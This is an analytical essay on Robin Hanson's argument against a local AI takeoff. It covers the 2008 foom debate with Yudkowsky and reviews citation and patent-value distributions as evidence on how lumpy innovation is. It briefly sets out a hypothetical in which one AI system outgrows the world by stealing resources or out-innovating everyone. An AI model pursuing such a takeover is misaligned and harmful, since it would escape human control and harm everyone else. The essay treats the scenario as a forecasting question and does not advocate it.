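# Citation distributions and the lumpiness of innovation as evidence about AI progress

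## What does it mean for innovation to be lumpy, and what did Hanson argue?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that no single artificial intelligence (AI) project is likely to leap far ahead of all the others. His reasons come mostly from the history and economics of innovation. He argues that new technology gets most of its value from many small improvements, and that a team that finds one of them gains only a small lead. In 2018 he proposed testing whether AI is an exception by looking at citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones. If AI research moved in unusually large steps, a few AI papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations.

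People who work on the risks of advanced AI have practical reasons to care whether Hanson is right. If one system will dominate, its designers have to make it safe before it takes off. If many systems of similar ability share the world, people can still rely on competition, law and politics, but they have to govern many systems instead of one.

### Large steps and small ones

Hanson uses "lumpiness" to mean the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Suppose two research fields each make 100 advances that add up to 100 units of progress. In the first field, every advance is worth 1 unit. In the second, one advance is worth 90.1 units and the other 99 are worth 0.1 each, so the second field is far lumpier. A team in the first field that makes an advance before its rivals leads them by 1% of the field's total progress. A team in the second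 field that makes the large advance first leads by about 90%, and keeps that lead until another team learns how to make the same advance.

Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson supposed that powerful AI is on average two centuries away. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, it has a half-percent chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it depends on a long series of steps, it might take 10% more or less than two centuries, but it will not arrive next year. A simple model gives the same contrast. Suppose each necessary advance comes after a random wait, and the expected total is 200 years. The standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 200 years if only one advance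 is needed, but 20 years if 100 advances are needed that take two years each on average.

Real fields lie somewhere between the two extremes, and saying where requires a few terms from statistics. Human height follows a bell curve. Most adults are close to the average height, and nobody has ever been twice as tall as the average. Wealth and earthquake sizes have heavy-tailed distributions, in which very large values are far more common than under a bell curve.

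The lognormal is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply. If the value of an advance depends on the importance of the problem, times the quality of the solution, times the number of people able to use it, the rare advance that does well on all three will be worth vastly more than the typical one. A number called sigma squared measures the spread of a lognormal. The top 1% of items hold about 9% of the total when sigma squared is 1, and about 37% when it is 4.

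The power law is another heavy-tailed distribution. In a power law, the share of items larger than x falls as x to the power of minus a, where a is called the tail exponent. If a is 2, items twice as large are a quarter as common. The largest items hold more of the total when a is smaller. The top 1% hold 10% of the total if a is 2, and about 46% if a is 1.2.

So we learn rather little from hearing that a field has a heavy-tailed distribution. The label applies whether the best 1% of advances supply 10% of the value or nearly half, so lumpiness is best treated as a matter of degree. Hanson's own usage also leaves the degree open. In *How Different AGI Software*, a 2016 post, he called innovations lumpy when the same effort can bring anything from a tiny gain to a huge one, so that occasionally a single innovation makes a product far more valuable. He added that big lumps are rare. *Lumpiness*,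 an entry in Issa Rice's online wiki, criticizes the term, with some justification, for leaving unclear how uneven a distribution must be to qualify, and whether even a bell curve would.

### The debate of 2008

Hanson came to the subject through an argument with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who then shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him. In late 2008, the two debated in a long series of posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". The institute later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

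Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. UberTool plans to keep its best improvements private until it can emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better computer tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an astonished audience. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a few more key insights would have saved him. He wrote that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

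Lumpiness entered the debate as one of fifteen factors that Hanson said affect how far the best competitor in a market gets ahead of the rest. He called it "lumpy design" and argued that the more a product's quality depends on a few crucial choices, the more quality will vary between firms. Some other factors narrow the gap, above all information leaks, which let rivals copy the leader. He thought leaks explained a good deal of history. The earliest form of life seems to have eliminated every competitor, while farming and industry spread with much less inequality between winners and losers, mainly because information had become harder to keep secret.

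Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list and added several of his own. He put the most weight on what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought this and the self-improvement curve it implies explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. So he and Hanson disagreed about more than the size of single advances.

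### Fast change everywhere, or in one place

Hanson thinks AI could change the world quickly. In *AI Risk, Again* (2023), he expected that, if past trends continue, the world economy will go through a transition of about a decade sometime in the next few centuries. It may then double every few months or faster, compared with about every fifteen years now. He thought AI was the most likely cause.

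Hanson doubts that there will be a local takeoff, a fast rise in capability concentrated in one AI system or team that leaves the rest of the world far behind. He describes the idea most fully in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017). In this scenario, a small team has an AI system, and both are tiny on a global scale. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, or overall design. This improves performance so much that the team and the system soon find several related innovations, which improve it further. Other teams advance much less in the meantime. Within hours to months, the system is better than the rest of the world combined at one key task, either stealing resources or innovating, and it uses that advantage to outgrow everyone else.

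Hanson points out that to accept this, one must believe that a team which starts small can become vastly better at improving its own abilities than everyone else combined, including similar teams trying to do the same. This goes beyond believing that machines will one day be far smarter than people, that this will happen soon, or that an economy of smart machines will grow at a tremendous rate. Better software may well make it easier to write still better software, but as Hanson argued on Overcoming Bias in 2014, such feedback gives one project little advantage if everyone else benefits from it nearly as much.

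In the same post, Hanson compares superintelligence to industry, which needed thousands of inventions and is spread across thousands of places. Someone in the year 1000 who heard that a powerful thing called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, might have pictured a blacksmith forging it alone and commanding everyone to bow down. Hanson thinks superintelligence will also need many inventions and be spread across many places, because he sees intelligence as a collection of many tools.

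### The argument of March 2018

By 2018 Yudkowsky believed that events had gone his way. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the board game Go without human examples and surpassed earlier programs, as evidence against Hanson. On a podcast with Sam Harris he asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". Hanson answered that March on Overcoming Bias, in a post with the title "How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?". Set out as premises, its argument runs:

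1. One team gets far ahead of the others only if it finds an unusually large advance.
2. Most of the value of innovation lies in many small advances, and this has held so far in computer science and AI too.
3. A field whose progress is lumpier should also show lumpier citations, because larger advances attract more of them.
4. Citation distributions are remarkably alike across research fields.
5. So AI is probably not exceptional, and a local takeoff is unlikely.

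Hanson starts by expecting AI to resemble other technologies, based on the historical record. He uses the citation data to answer an opponent who accepts that record but argues that AI is special. If citations turned out to be a poor guide to the size of advances, he would lose his evidence that AI is ordinary, but the historical record would still be a reason to presume it is until someone showed otherwise.

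The first premise is weaker than it looks. Hanson wrote only that lumpy progress is the main reason he understands for expecting a local takeoff, and he had mentioned another a few months earlier, in his 2017 description of foom. There, a system might also reach a level at which a threshold effect or an economy of scale gives it abilities out of proportion to its size, without a great discovery.

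Hanson added the appeal to citations late, in his 2018 post, which gave both sides something they could measure. Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage from Hanson's book *The Age of Em* with fifteen numbered arguments against a local explosion, none of which mention citations. Several concern the size of advances, for example that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses.

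Hanson would also have reason to change his mind if recent papers in machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data) had a much more unequal distribution of citations than papers in other fields. He thought this test would work even for someone who believed that only machine learning is lumpy, and only in the last five years, because there should be enough papers to show it. He expected to find nothing unusual, but he did not run the test himself. He relied on an article in *Science* for the claim that citation distributions are similar across fields, and his post contains no separate count for machine learning.

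Over the following days, Hanson added two notes. In the first, he acknowledged that citations might reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would show the same citation pattern however lumpy its progress. He thought this unlikely. In the second, he suggested that the value of patents, and the citations they receive, might be more directly relevant than citations between papers.

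### Unequal, unusually unequal, and sudden

Both sides agree that advances differ in size. Hanson compares them to earthquakes. One big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes are distributed, and he argues that one impressive AI result should not much change the estimate for AI, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. In an interview with AI Impacts, he conceded that AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, was "a lump", but he did not think it was out of line with seventy years of computing.

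A further claim is that AI's advances vary more in size than those of other fields. The citation test addresses this claim, but *Lumpiness* raises a good objection to resting so much on it. Citations are already very unequal, so typical lumpiness might be enough for a local takeoff. Comparing fields doesn't show how lumpy they all are. If every field owed half of its progress to one discovery in a hundred, the citation curves would all match and AI would look ordinary, yet a lucky team could still get far ahead of its rivals.

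Hanson's argument therefore also needs the level of lumpiness that fields share to be low. In the AI Impacts interview, he claimed that citations are "not that lumpy" because most papers have few citations and the few most-cited papers hold a relatively small fraction of the total. Similarity between fields cannot establish this, since all fields could be similarly lumpy and still very lumpy.

A capability jump is a separate concept, meaning a large rise in what an AI system can do over a time that is short relative to the earlier trend. Small advances might produce one. *Lumpiness* describes a hypothetical AI that needs many small improvements and hardly gets better with most of them, until one more carries it over a threshold, like the last missing gear in a machine. A large advance may also produce no jump. Hanson told AI Impacts that big ideas usually need many smaller ones to make them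 work, which spreads their effect over time. He recalled a record of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800. Progress was not perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up a small fraction of the total gain.

A jump does not have to be local either. If every leading laboratory crossed the same threshold within a few months, the world would change very fast and nobody would be far ahead. For one project to take over, its advance would have to be large, broad enough to improve abilities of every kind, and secret for a long time. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) called each of these quite rare.

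### Wider scopes and bigger tasks

Hanson has restated the argument several times. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he grants that change is often lumpy within a small area of technology, but adds that "lumpy local changes aggregate into smoother change over wider scopes". Suppose the economy contains 100 kinds of mental work of equal value, and a breakthrough doubles output in one of them overnight. The total output of mental work rises by only 1%. If breakthroughs in the other areas come at other times, the total climbs fairly steadily. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, recorded a real example in its notes of a conversation with Hanson, in which advances in software gave Google an advantage that was large in its own industry but small beside the world economy.

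The arithmetic depends on each breakthrough improving only its own area. The gains from one discovery that improved all 100 kinds of work at once would not average out, and believers in a local takeoff have such a discovery in mind. Hanson answers that it would be a far bigger breakthrough than any within energy, transport or shelter, and so even less like anything in the record.

By May 2022, Hanson had seen the first large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, and he conceded a little. In "Foom Update", a post from that month that Panickssery reprints in full in *Our Future*, he wrote that the new systems suggested that architecture substantially influenced performance, though not obviously more than in earlier AI. He also noted that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, which he took as weak evidence against a runaway leader.

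Another restatement, *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), responds to a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence*. Drexler argued that powerful AI is safer when it consists of many specific services, often from separate firms, each with a task too narrow to give it any reason to take over the world. Hanson saw this argument as related to his own, which is about the lumpiness of innovations, but distinct from it. Drexler's is about the lumpiness of tasks, meaning how much work one system has to do as a single unit because splitting it up would be inefficient.

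Innovation can be lumpy when tasks are not, and vice versa. One major discovery might improve a thousand small services sold by a thousand firms. Or thousands of modest improvements might add up to one large system that does everything, because it works better than separate systems would. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher whose criticism of Drexler the post quotes, expected something like the second case. He thought services would come first, and a single unified agent would then outperform them at most tasks.

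Hanson thought the expectation of one huge AI sounded like the old prediction that capitalism would end in a few giant firms, and he suspected that it repeats the same mistake. Economists who study when firms make things themselves and when they buy them from others generally find that firms stay smaller unless tight coordination gives them a reason to grow. Citation counts cannot settle whether Hanson is right, because they might at best measure the size of discoveries, not how much work a single system will do.

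## How unequal are citations, and does the inequality differ between fields?

*Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) is the best-known evidence that citations follow the same pattern in every field. It counts how often later articles cited papers from 14 fields in Web of Science, a large database of journal articles. The papers were mostly published in 1999. The raw counts differ greatly between fields, probably in part because authors in some fields cite more papers per article. Papers with 100 citations are about 50 times more common in developmental biology than in aerospace engineering.

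To remove these differences, Radicchi and colleagues divided each paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year to get its relative citation count. Aerospace papers from 1999 had 5.65 citations on average, so one with 20 citations has a relative count of 3.5. Papers in developmental biology had 38.67 on average, so one with 100 citations ranks lower, with a relative count of 2.6.

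After this division, the curves for all 14 fields nearly coincided. As a check, the team pooled the papers from every field, ranked them by relative count and took the top 20%. If relative counts follow the same curve in every field, about 20% of each field's papers should be in that group. The fields' actual percentages had a standard deviation of 1.15 points, slightly more than the 1.09 expected from chance alone. Ranking by raw count instead gave a standard deviation of 12.37 points. The match was looser for the top 40% by relative count, with a standard deviation of 2.58 points where chance would give 1.33. For three of the fields, the team also compared papers from 1990, 1999 and 2004 and found much the same curve each time.

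They fitted this shared curve with a lognormal. If x is a paper's relative citation count, the density of papers at x is:

F(x) = 1 / (xσ√(2π)) × exp(−(ln x − μ)² / (2σ²))

Here μ is the mean of ln x. Relative counts have an average of 1 by construction, so μ must equal −σ²/2 and only σ² has to be fitted. For all fields together, σ² was 1.3. Fits to individual fields ranged from 1.0 in microbiology and agricultural economics to 1.8 in anesthesiology. Mathematics and cybernetics (the only computer science category in the study) were both at 1.3, although the estimate for mathematics had a large margin of error (±0.4).

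### From the curve to shares of citations

We can calculate how concentrated citations are from σ² = 1.3 alone. Weighting each paper in the lognormal by its citations gives another lognormal with the same σ, shifted up by σ² on the log scale. The top fraction p of papers therefore holds a share Φ(σ − z) of all citations. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which gives the fraction of a bell curve below a given point, and z is the point with a fraction 1 − p below it.

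For the top 1% of papers, z is 2.33 and σ is 1.14, so their share of citations is Φ(−1.19), or about 12%. The top 10% receive about 44%, and the bottom half about 13%. The median paper has 52% of the average number of citations, and fewer than 30% of papers reach the average.

The fitted values of sigma squared imply that the top 1% of papers in a field receive about 9% to 16% of its citations, depending on the field. Some of this variation is probably noise, since all the fitted values except the one for anesthesiology were compatible within two standard deviations.

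A single paper holds much less. Radicchi and colleagues list the number of papers in each field, the average number of citations and the citations of the most-cited paper, from which we can compute the top paper's share of the total:

| Field and year | Papers | Average citations | Citations of the top paper | Top paper's share of the total | σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 1999 | 8,440 | 5.97 | 191 | 0.4% | 1.3 |
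| Developmental biology, 1999 | 2,982 | 38.67 | 520 | 0.5% | 1.3 |
| Anesthesiology, 1999 | 3,472 | 13.25 | 282 | 0.6% | 1.8 |
| Nuclear physics, 1999 | 3,965 | 10.92 | 434 | 1.0% | 1.4 |
| Cybernetics, 1999 | 704 | 8.49 | 100 | 1.7% | 1.3 |
| Neuroimaging, 1990 | 444 | 25.26 | 518 | 4.6% | 1.1 |

The top paper's share of its field's citations depends heavily on how many papers are counted. The top paper in mathematics had 32 times the average number of citations, and the one in cybernetics only 12 times. The cybernetics paper still has a larger share, because it was counted with 703 others and the mathematics paper with more than 8,000. The top neuroimaging paper has the largest share of any in the study, in a year when the field was still tiny. Pooling ten years of papers instead of one would shrink most of these shares roughly tenfold.

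So citations are highly unequal, but no single paper dominates. Hanson's remark to AI Impacts in 2019 that citations are "not that lumpy" is right about single papers. If citations measured the size of advances, the team with the most-cited nuclear physics paper of 1999 would have contributed only 1% of that year's progress in its field. But the remark describes the top tenth of papers poorly, since they receive nearly half of all citations. The interview summary's stronger claim that academic progress, measured by citations, "is not lumpy in any field" goes too far, because the top 1% of papers receive an eighth of the citations.

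Hanson's argument is about one team getting ahead, so the figure for single papers is the more relevant one, provided that the top papers come from many different teams and no single team could produce dozens of them. These data don't show whether that is true, because they count papers rather than teams.

### How far fields differ

*Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) tested the claim on 184 fields in the sciences and social sciences, instead of only fourteen, using papers from 1999 and ten years of citations for each. Across all the fields, a tenth of papers had a relative citation count above 2.36. If every field followed the same curve, about a tenth of the papers in each field would be above 2.36.

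In 55 of the 184 fields, the proportion was below 9% or above 11%, compared with about 13 fields expected by chance. It ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. Fields with few citations per paper, many of them in engineering, materials science and the social sciences, tended to have too many papers above the line. Most of this variation is systematic, because fields with a high or low proportion in 1999 tended to have one in 1994 as well (correlation 0.69). Waltman and colleagues concluded that many fields have fairly similar distributions, but that universality for all of science is "not warranted".

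Much of the disagreement comes from uncited papers. Radicchi and colleagues left them out and reported that including them made no difference to their results. Waltman and colleagues included them and found a substantial difference. About two-thirds of the papers in aerospace and petroleum engineering had no citations after ten years, while behavioral sciences had almost no uncited papers. When Waltman and colleagues removed uncited papers, only 23 of 176 fields were outside the 9–11% band, compared with the 14 expected by chance.

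Including uncited papers also makes a field look more unequal. In aerospace engineering, Radicchi and colleagues found a sigma squared of 1.4 among cited papers, so the top 1% of those hold about 13% of citations. If there are two uncited papers for every cited one, the top 1% of all papers are the top 3% of cited papers, and they hold about a quarter of citations. The most-cited paper's share stays the same, because uncited papers add nothing to the total. Whether we include them therefore matters less for judging how far one advance can put a team ahead.

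A bigger problem with using this test as evidence about lumpiness is that two fields can look the same on it when one is much lumpier than the other. A field with a wider lognormal has more papers with very high citation counts, but its typical paper is also further below the average. Near the top 10% line these two effects almost cancel. If we leave out uncited papers, the line is 2.25 times the average. A field with a sigma squared of 1.3 then has 10.0% of its papers above the line, and a field with a sigma squared of 3 has 9.1%, so both would pass the test. But the top 1% of papers receive 12% of citations in the first field and 28% in the second.

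Waltman and colleagues repeated the test for the top 5%, where the cancellation is weaker. Relative to the expected proportion, fields varied about twice as much at the top 5% as at the top 10%. We would expect this if fields differ more in their most-cited papers than in the rest. They also found that fields looked much less alike when they counted only three years of citations, which is a problem for any comparison that relies on very recent papers.

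### A second number for each field

Radicchi and Castellano (2012), in *A reverse engineering approach to the suppression of citation biases*, returned to the question with about 2.9 million papers from six years between 1980 and 2004, this time including uncited ones. They accepted that dividing by the average does not make all fields coincide. Instead of proposing another correction and checking whether it worked, they pooled all the papers, matched each field's papers to papers of the same rank in the pool, and looked at what transformation this required. For nearly every field, a simple formula was enough:

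c′ = a × c^α

Here c is the citation count at a given rank in the pool, and c′ is the count at the same rank in the field. The factor a adjusts for the field's overall citation level, much as dividing by the average does. The exponent α adjusts for how spread out the field's citations are. If both distributions were exactly lognormal, α would be the field's σ divided by the pool's.

The exponents cluster around 0.85, so most fields have a similar spread, but some differ. For papers from 1999, α was 0.77 in agronomy, 0.93 in genetics and 1.19 in software engineering. Where one paper in the pool has ten times the citations of another, the papers at the same ranks differ by a factor of about 6 in agronomy and about 15 in software engineering. These differences persisted for almost 30 years, during which α stayed between 0.74 and 0.82 in agronomy and between 1.04 and 1.32 in software engineering.

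By a rough estimate, the top 1% of papers receive about 10% of citations in agronomy and about 23% in software engineering. This assumes that a field with the typical exponent of 0.85 has a sigma squared of 1.3. It also assumes that citations follow lognormal curves, which is only approximately right, but the gap between the two fields is too wide for that alone to explain.

Radicchi and Castellano still call citation distributions universal, meaning that they all belong to one family of curves. That description suits their aim of comparing papers fairly across fields, but it is of little use to Hanson. He uses lumpiness to mean spread, which can differ within the family, and a correction that removes those differences removes what his test is supposed to detect. The clustering around 0.85 does help him, though it allows for exceptions, and software engineering seems to be one.

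More recent figures also vary with the choice of papers. *Universality of citation distributions for academic institutions and journals* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2014) found that the top 25% of papers from a typical university or research institute hold about 75% of its citations. In statistics and data science, *StatCite* (2026) reports that the top 20% of articles hold about 80% of citations. The lognormal of Radicchi and colleagues would give them 62%, and a lognormal would need a sigma squared of about 2.8 to match the 80% figure. But *StatCite* covers one area of research and counts only citations between papers in its dataset, so part of the gap may come from the method.

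### The most-cited papers

A local takeoff would require an advance far larger than usual, so the upper tail of the citation distribution matters more than the bulk. Researchers also disagree most about the shape of this tail. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed a power law for highly cited papers in 1965. Later researchers have defended power laws, lognormals and several other curves, many of which are nearly indistinguishable over most of the range.

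A lognormal and a power law imply very different numbers of extremely highly cited papers. Under the lognormal with a sigma squared of 1.3, papers with at least 400 times the average number of citations are about 25,000 times rarer than papers with at least 40 times the average. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 2.15, they are only about 140 times rarer. Someone who fits a lognormal to ordinary papers and extends it to the most cited ones could therefore badly underestimate how often enormous successes happen.

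Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway Events Dominate the Heavy Tail of Citation Distributions*, compared lognormal and power-law fits for 418,438 physics papers from the 1980s, using citations up to July 2008. A lognormal fitted well for papers with fewer than 400 citations, which were 99.7% of the total. Above that, papers had more citations than the lognormal predicted. A power law with a tail exponent of 2.15 fitted better there, but it also failed above 1,000 citations. The average paper had 24 citations, so a lognormal with a sigma squared of 1.3 would put about 25 papers above 1,000, but there were 190.

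Golosovsky and Solomon call these papers "runaways" because they keep attracting citations long after most papers of their age have stopped. They picked out 89 physics papers from 1984 that each had 30 or 31 citations by the end of 1986. By 2008, their citation counts ranged from 40 to 2,254. The extreme tail therefore takes decades to develop, and a count made after five or ten years will miss part of it.

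The excess does not necessarily mean that the process behind citations follows a power law. In *Citation models and research evaluation*, Traag (2022) reviews the studies and concludes that citations are approximately lognormal, and that power-law tails most likely arise when researchers mix several lognormals. If we pool papers from years or subfields with different averages, the papers from the groups with the highest averages will stretch the tail. Which explanation is right may not matter for a forecast, because AI research is also a mixture of subfields and a large advance in any of them would count.

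Physics may also be unusual. Brzezinski (2014), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested whether citations to the most-cited papers follow a power law in 27 fields, using five years of citations from Scopus, another large database. He rejected the power law in 13 fields, including mathematics and computer science, mostly because the tail thinned out faster than a power law allows. In the other 14 it was plausible, but usually no better than a lognormal or other alternatives. It seemed to be the best choice only in physics and astronomy. Where it was plausible, it covered less than 1% of papers in most fields, with tail exponents between about 2.2 and 3.7. Computer science had the lowest fitted exponent of all 27 fields, about 1.8, which would mean the heaviest tail, but the power law fitted badly there.

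Later research has not established a single distribution for citations. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) places real citation distributions between a lognormal and a power law. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) argues that neither can describe citations universally, because the tails keep growing. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) also states that there is "no universal distribution."

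The similarity between fields also weakens among the most cited papers. Golosovsky (2020), in *Universality of citation distributions and its explanation*, compared physics, mathematics and economics papers published in 1984. When he divided citations by each field's average, the curves coincided for counts made in 1990 but diverged for later counts. So the evidence that fields are alike is strongest for ordinary and moderately successful papers, and weaker for the few that resemble the kind of advance Hanson and his critics were arguing about.

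Even with these heavier tails, no single paper dominates. The most cited of Golosovsky and Solomon's runaways have at least a thousand times the average number of citations, but a paper with exactly a thousand times the average would hold only 0.24% of the citations to that decade of physics. Under a power law, the top paper's share shrinks as a field grows unless the tail exponent is 1 or lower, and all the estimates above are well over 1. A heavy tail does make it more likely that some paper will have hundreds of times the average impact, which could be a large share of the total in a field of several hundred papers but would be a tiny share in a field of several hundred thousand.

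## Does most of the value of innovation come from small contributions?

Hanson's premise is that small advances provide most of the value of innovation. Citations measure that value only indirectly. In his 2018 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson based the premise on a "vast literature" about research and innovation.

Economists who have estimated the value of patented inventions usually find that the most valuable 10% earn well over half of the money. Hanson's claim that most of the value comes from small contributions may still be right about improvements in performance, which matter more for his argument. But those improvements are harder to measure, and much of the work behind them never appears in patent data.

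### Where "small" ends

Hanson doesn't say how small an innovation has to be to count as small, and the answer can decide whether his claim is true. Suppose the values of innovations follow a power law with tail exponent a, and the least valuable is worth m. A fraction p of innovations are then worth more than m × p^(−1/a). In a power law, the innovations above any cut-off are worth a/(a − 1) times the cut-off on average, so the top fraction p are worth p^(−1/a) times as much as the average innovation. Multiplying by p gives their share of the total value:

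share = p^(1 − 1/a)

| Tail exponent a | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 10% | Fraction of innovations that hold half the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 22% | 35% |
| 2 | 10% | 32% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% | 12.5% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 68% | 1.6% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% | 0.05% |

If "small" means everything outside the top 1%, small innovations hold most of the value whenever a is above 1.18. The threshold rises to 1.43 if "small" means the bottom 90%, and to 2 if it means innovations worth less than the average. In a field with an exponent of 1.3, it is true both that the bottom 99% of innovations supply nearly two-thirds of the value and that the top 10% supply nearly 60% of it.

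The formula stops working when a is 1 or less. The average of the distribution is then infinite, and in any sample a few of the largest values make up much of the total. When a is 0.7, the total is on average about 3.3 times the largest value, however large the sample. The most valuable invention's share of total value therefore doesn't shrink as a field grows, unlike the most-cited paper's share of citations.

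### What inventions earn

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on the returns from inventions and innovations. The top 10% took between 48% and 93% of the total. A companion paper, Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000), in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*, describes the samples and fits a power law to the upper part of each:

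| Sample | Number | Measure of value | Share of the top 10% | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German patents, German inventions | 772 | Owners' estimates | 88% | 0.87 |
| German patents, US inventions | 222 | Owners' estimates | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patents | 118 | Royalties, 1977–1995 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Patents of six US universities | 350–466 | Royalties in each year, 1991–1994 | 91.5–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
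| Startups, Venture Economics data | 383 | Gains of venture capital funds | 62% | 0.97 |
| Startups, Horsley Keogh data | 670 | Gains of venture capital funds | 59% | 0.90 |
| Newly listed technology companies | 110 | Share value in 1995 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | Estimated profits | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980–1984 | 66 | Estimated profits | 48% | 1.36 |

The owners' estimates come from a survey about inventions with German patent applications from 1977. *Apportioning Value In Patent Portfolio License And Sale Agreements* (Vigil and Zhang, 2022), a review by two consultants for use in patent lawsuits, describes the question. The survey asked owners for the smallest sum they would have sold the patent for if they had known how profitable it would be. They chose from five bands, ranging from below 40,000 German marks to above 5 million. The survey covered only patents whose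 owners had paid the renewal fees for the full term, until 1995. Less valuable patents had already lapsed, and including them would make the top 10%'s share even larger.

The later drug sample is the only one in which the bottom 90% earned more than half of the total. Scherer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because several patents often protect one drug, so each drug pools the value of several inventions. They also warn that their figures may understate the inequality, because they assume the same profit margin for every drug and the best sellers may well have had higher margins. In all these data, whether most of the value is in small contributions depends on what we count as one contribution, and a narrow unit such as a patent tends to give a more unequal distribution than a whole product.

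The sample of listed companies also shows how large a share of the total value one company can account for. Scherer and colleagues followed technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986, and calculated what $1,000 set aside for each in 1983 would have become. By the end of 1995, the 110 investments were worth $534,580, including $77,565 from Adobe Systems, $74,130 from Concord Computing and $55,980 from Amgen. These three companies accounted for 39% of the value, and Adobe for 15%. The top paper in nuclear physics, by comparison, had 1% of its field's citations. But the investment in Adobe was still worth far less than the other 109 combined, while in a local takeoff one team overtakes everyone else combined.

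Economists disagree about the very top of the distribution. Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (*Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, 1997) fitted three curves to the German survey data and found that a lognormal fitted better than a power law. If the top 10% hold 88% of the value, a lognormal has a sigma squared of about 6, compared with 1.3 for citations. The top 1% then hold about 55% of the value, while the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of citations.

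Silverberg and Verspagen (2007), in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, agree that the distributions look roughly lognormal overall, but argue that the upper tail is heavier than a lognormal's. They estimated tail exponents of about 0.6 to 1 for financial returns, using surveys of patent values from the Netherlands and the UK and Harvard's income from patent licenses. They point out that the distribution may therefore have no finite average.

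This disagreement affects how much we can learn from past inventions. Under a lognormal distribution, the best invention's share of the total value eventually shrinks as inventions accumulate. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.7, doubling the number of inventions typically makes the best one worth 2.7 times as much, so a long history without an enormous success is only weak evidence against one later. Scherer and Harhoff draw a related lesson for governments and investors, that much depends on luck even across a large number of projects.

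### Estimates from fees and share prices

Owners may misjudge what their patents are worth, so economists have also tried to infer values from what owners and investors do. In many countries, owners must pay periodic fees to keep a patent in force, and the fees usually rise with the patent's age. A sensible owner pays only if the patent's expected future benefits exceed the fee. Economists can therefore estimate how many patents were worth more than each fee by counting how many lapse at each age.

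Vigil and Zhang summarize several such studies. In 1986, Ariel Pakes found that the top 10% of patents held 69% of the value in France, 56% in the UK and 47% in Germany. A 2002 study of about 70,000 US patents put the figure at 70%. These figures are least reliable for the most valuable patents, which matter most here. An owner who pays the highest fee must think the patent is worth more than that, but the payment is the same whether it is worth ten times the fee or ten thousand times. The researcher has to assume how values above the fee are distributed, and the estimated share of the top 1% depends heavily on that assumption.

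In *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2017) used share prices to estimate the value of each of 1.8 million US patents granted to listed companies between 1926 and 2010. The US patent office publishes new patents on Tuesdays. For each patent, they took the company's share return from the Tuesday it was published to that Thursday and subtracted the market's return. They then estimated how much of the remainder was due to the patent and multiplied that amount by the company's market value.

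Investors often know about an application before the patent is granted, so the share price moves by less than the patent is worth. About 56% of applications succeed, so the grant adds only the remaining 44% of the patent's value to the price. Kogan and colleagues therefore multiplied their estimates by 1/0.44, or 2.27. When a company received several patents on the same day, they divided the total equally among them.

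The median patent was worth an estimated $3.2 million in 1982 dollars, and the average was $10.4 million. One patent in a hundred was worth more than $121 million, so the top 1% held at least 12% of the total value. In a more extreme case, Amazon patented a way to use customers' electronic shopping carts to recommend other products in 2001, and its shares rose 34% in two days, adding $900 million to its market value.

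However, these estimates are a better guide to the size of companies than to the value of individual inventions. Most of a share price's movement over three days has nothing to do with a patent, so the method attributes only a small rise to almost every grant. The estimated rise is 0.27% for the median patent and 1.07% at the 99th percentile, a ratio of four. The same ratio for dollar values is 38, largely because the rise is multiplied by the company's market value, which varies widely. A minor patent at a giant company can therefore easily look more valuable than an important one at a small company. When Kogan and colleagues added company size to a statistical model of patent values, the share of the variation it explained rose from 21% to 71%.

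### Whether citations track value

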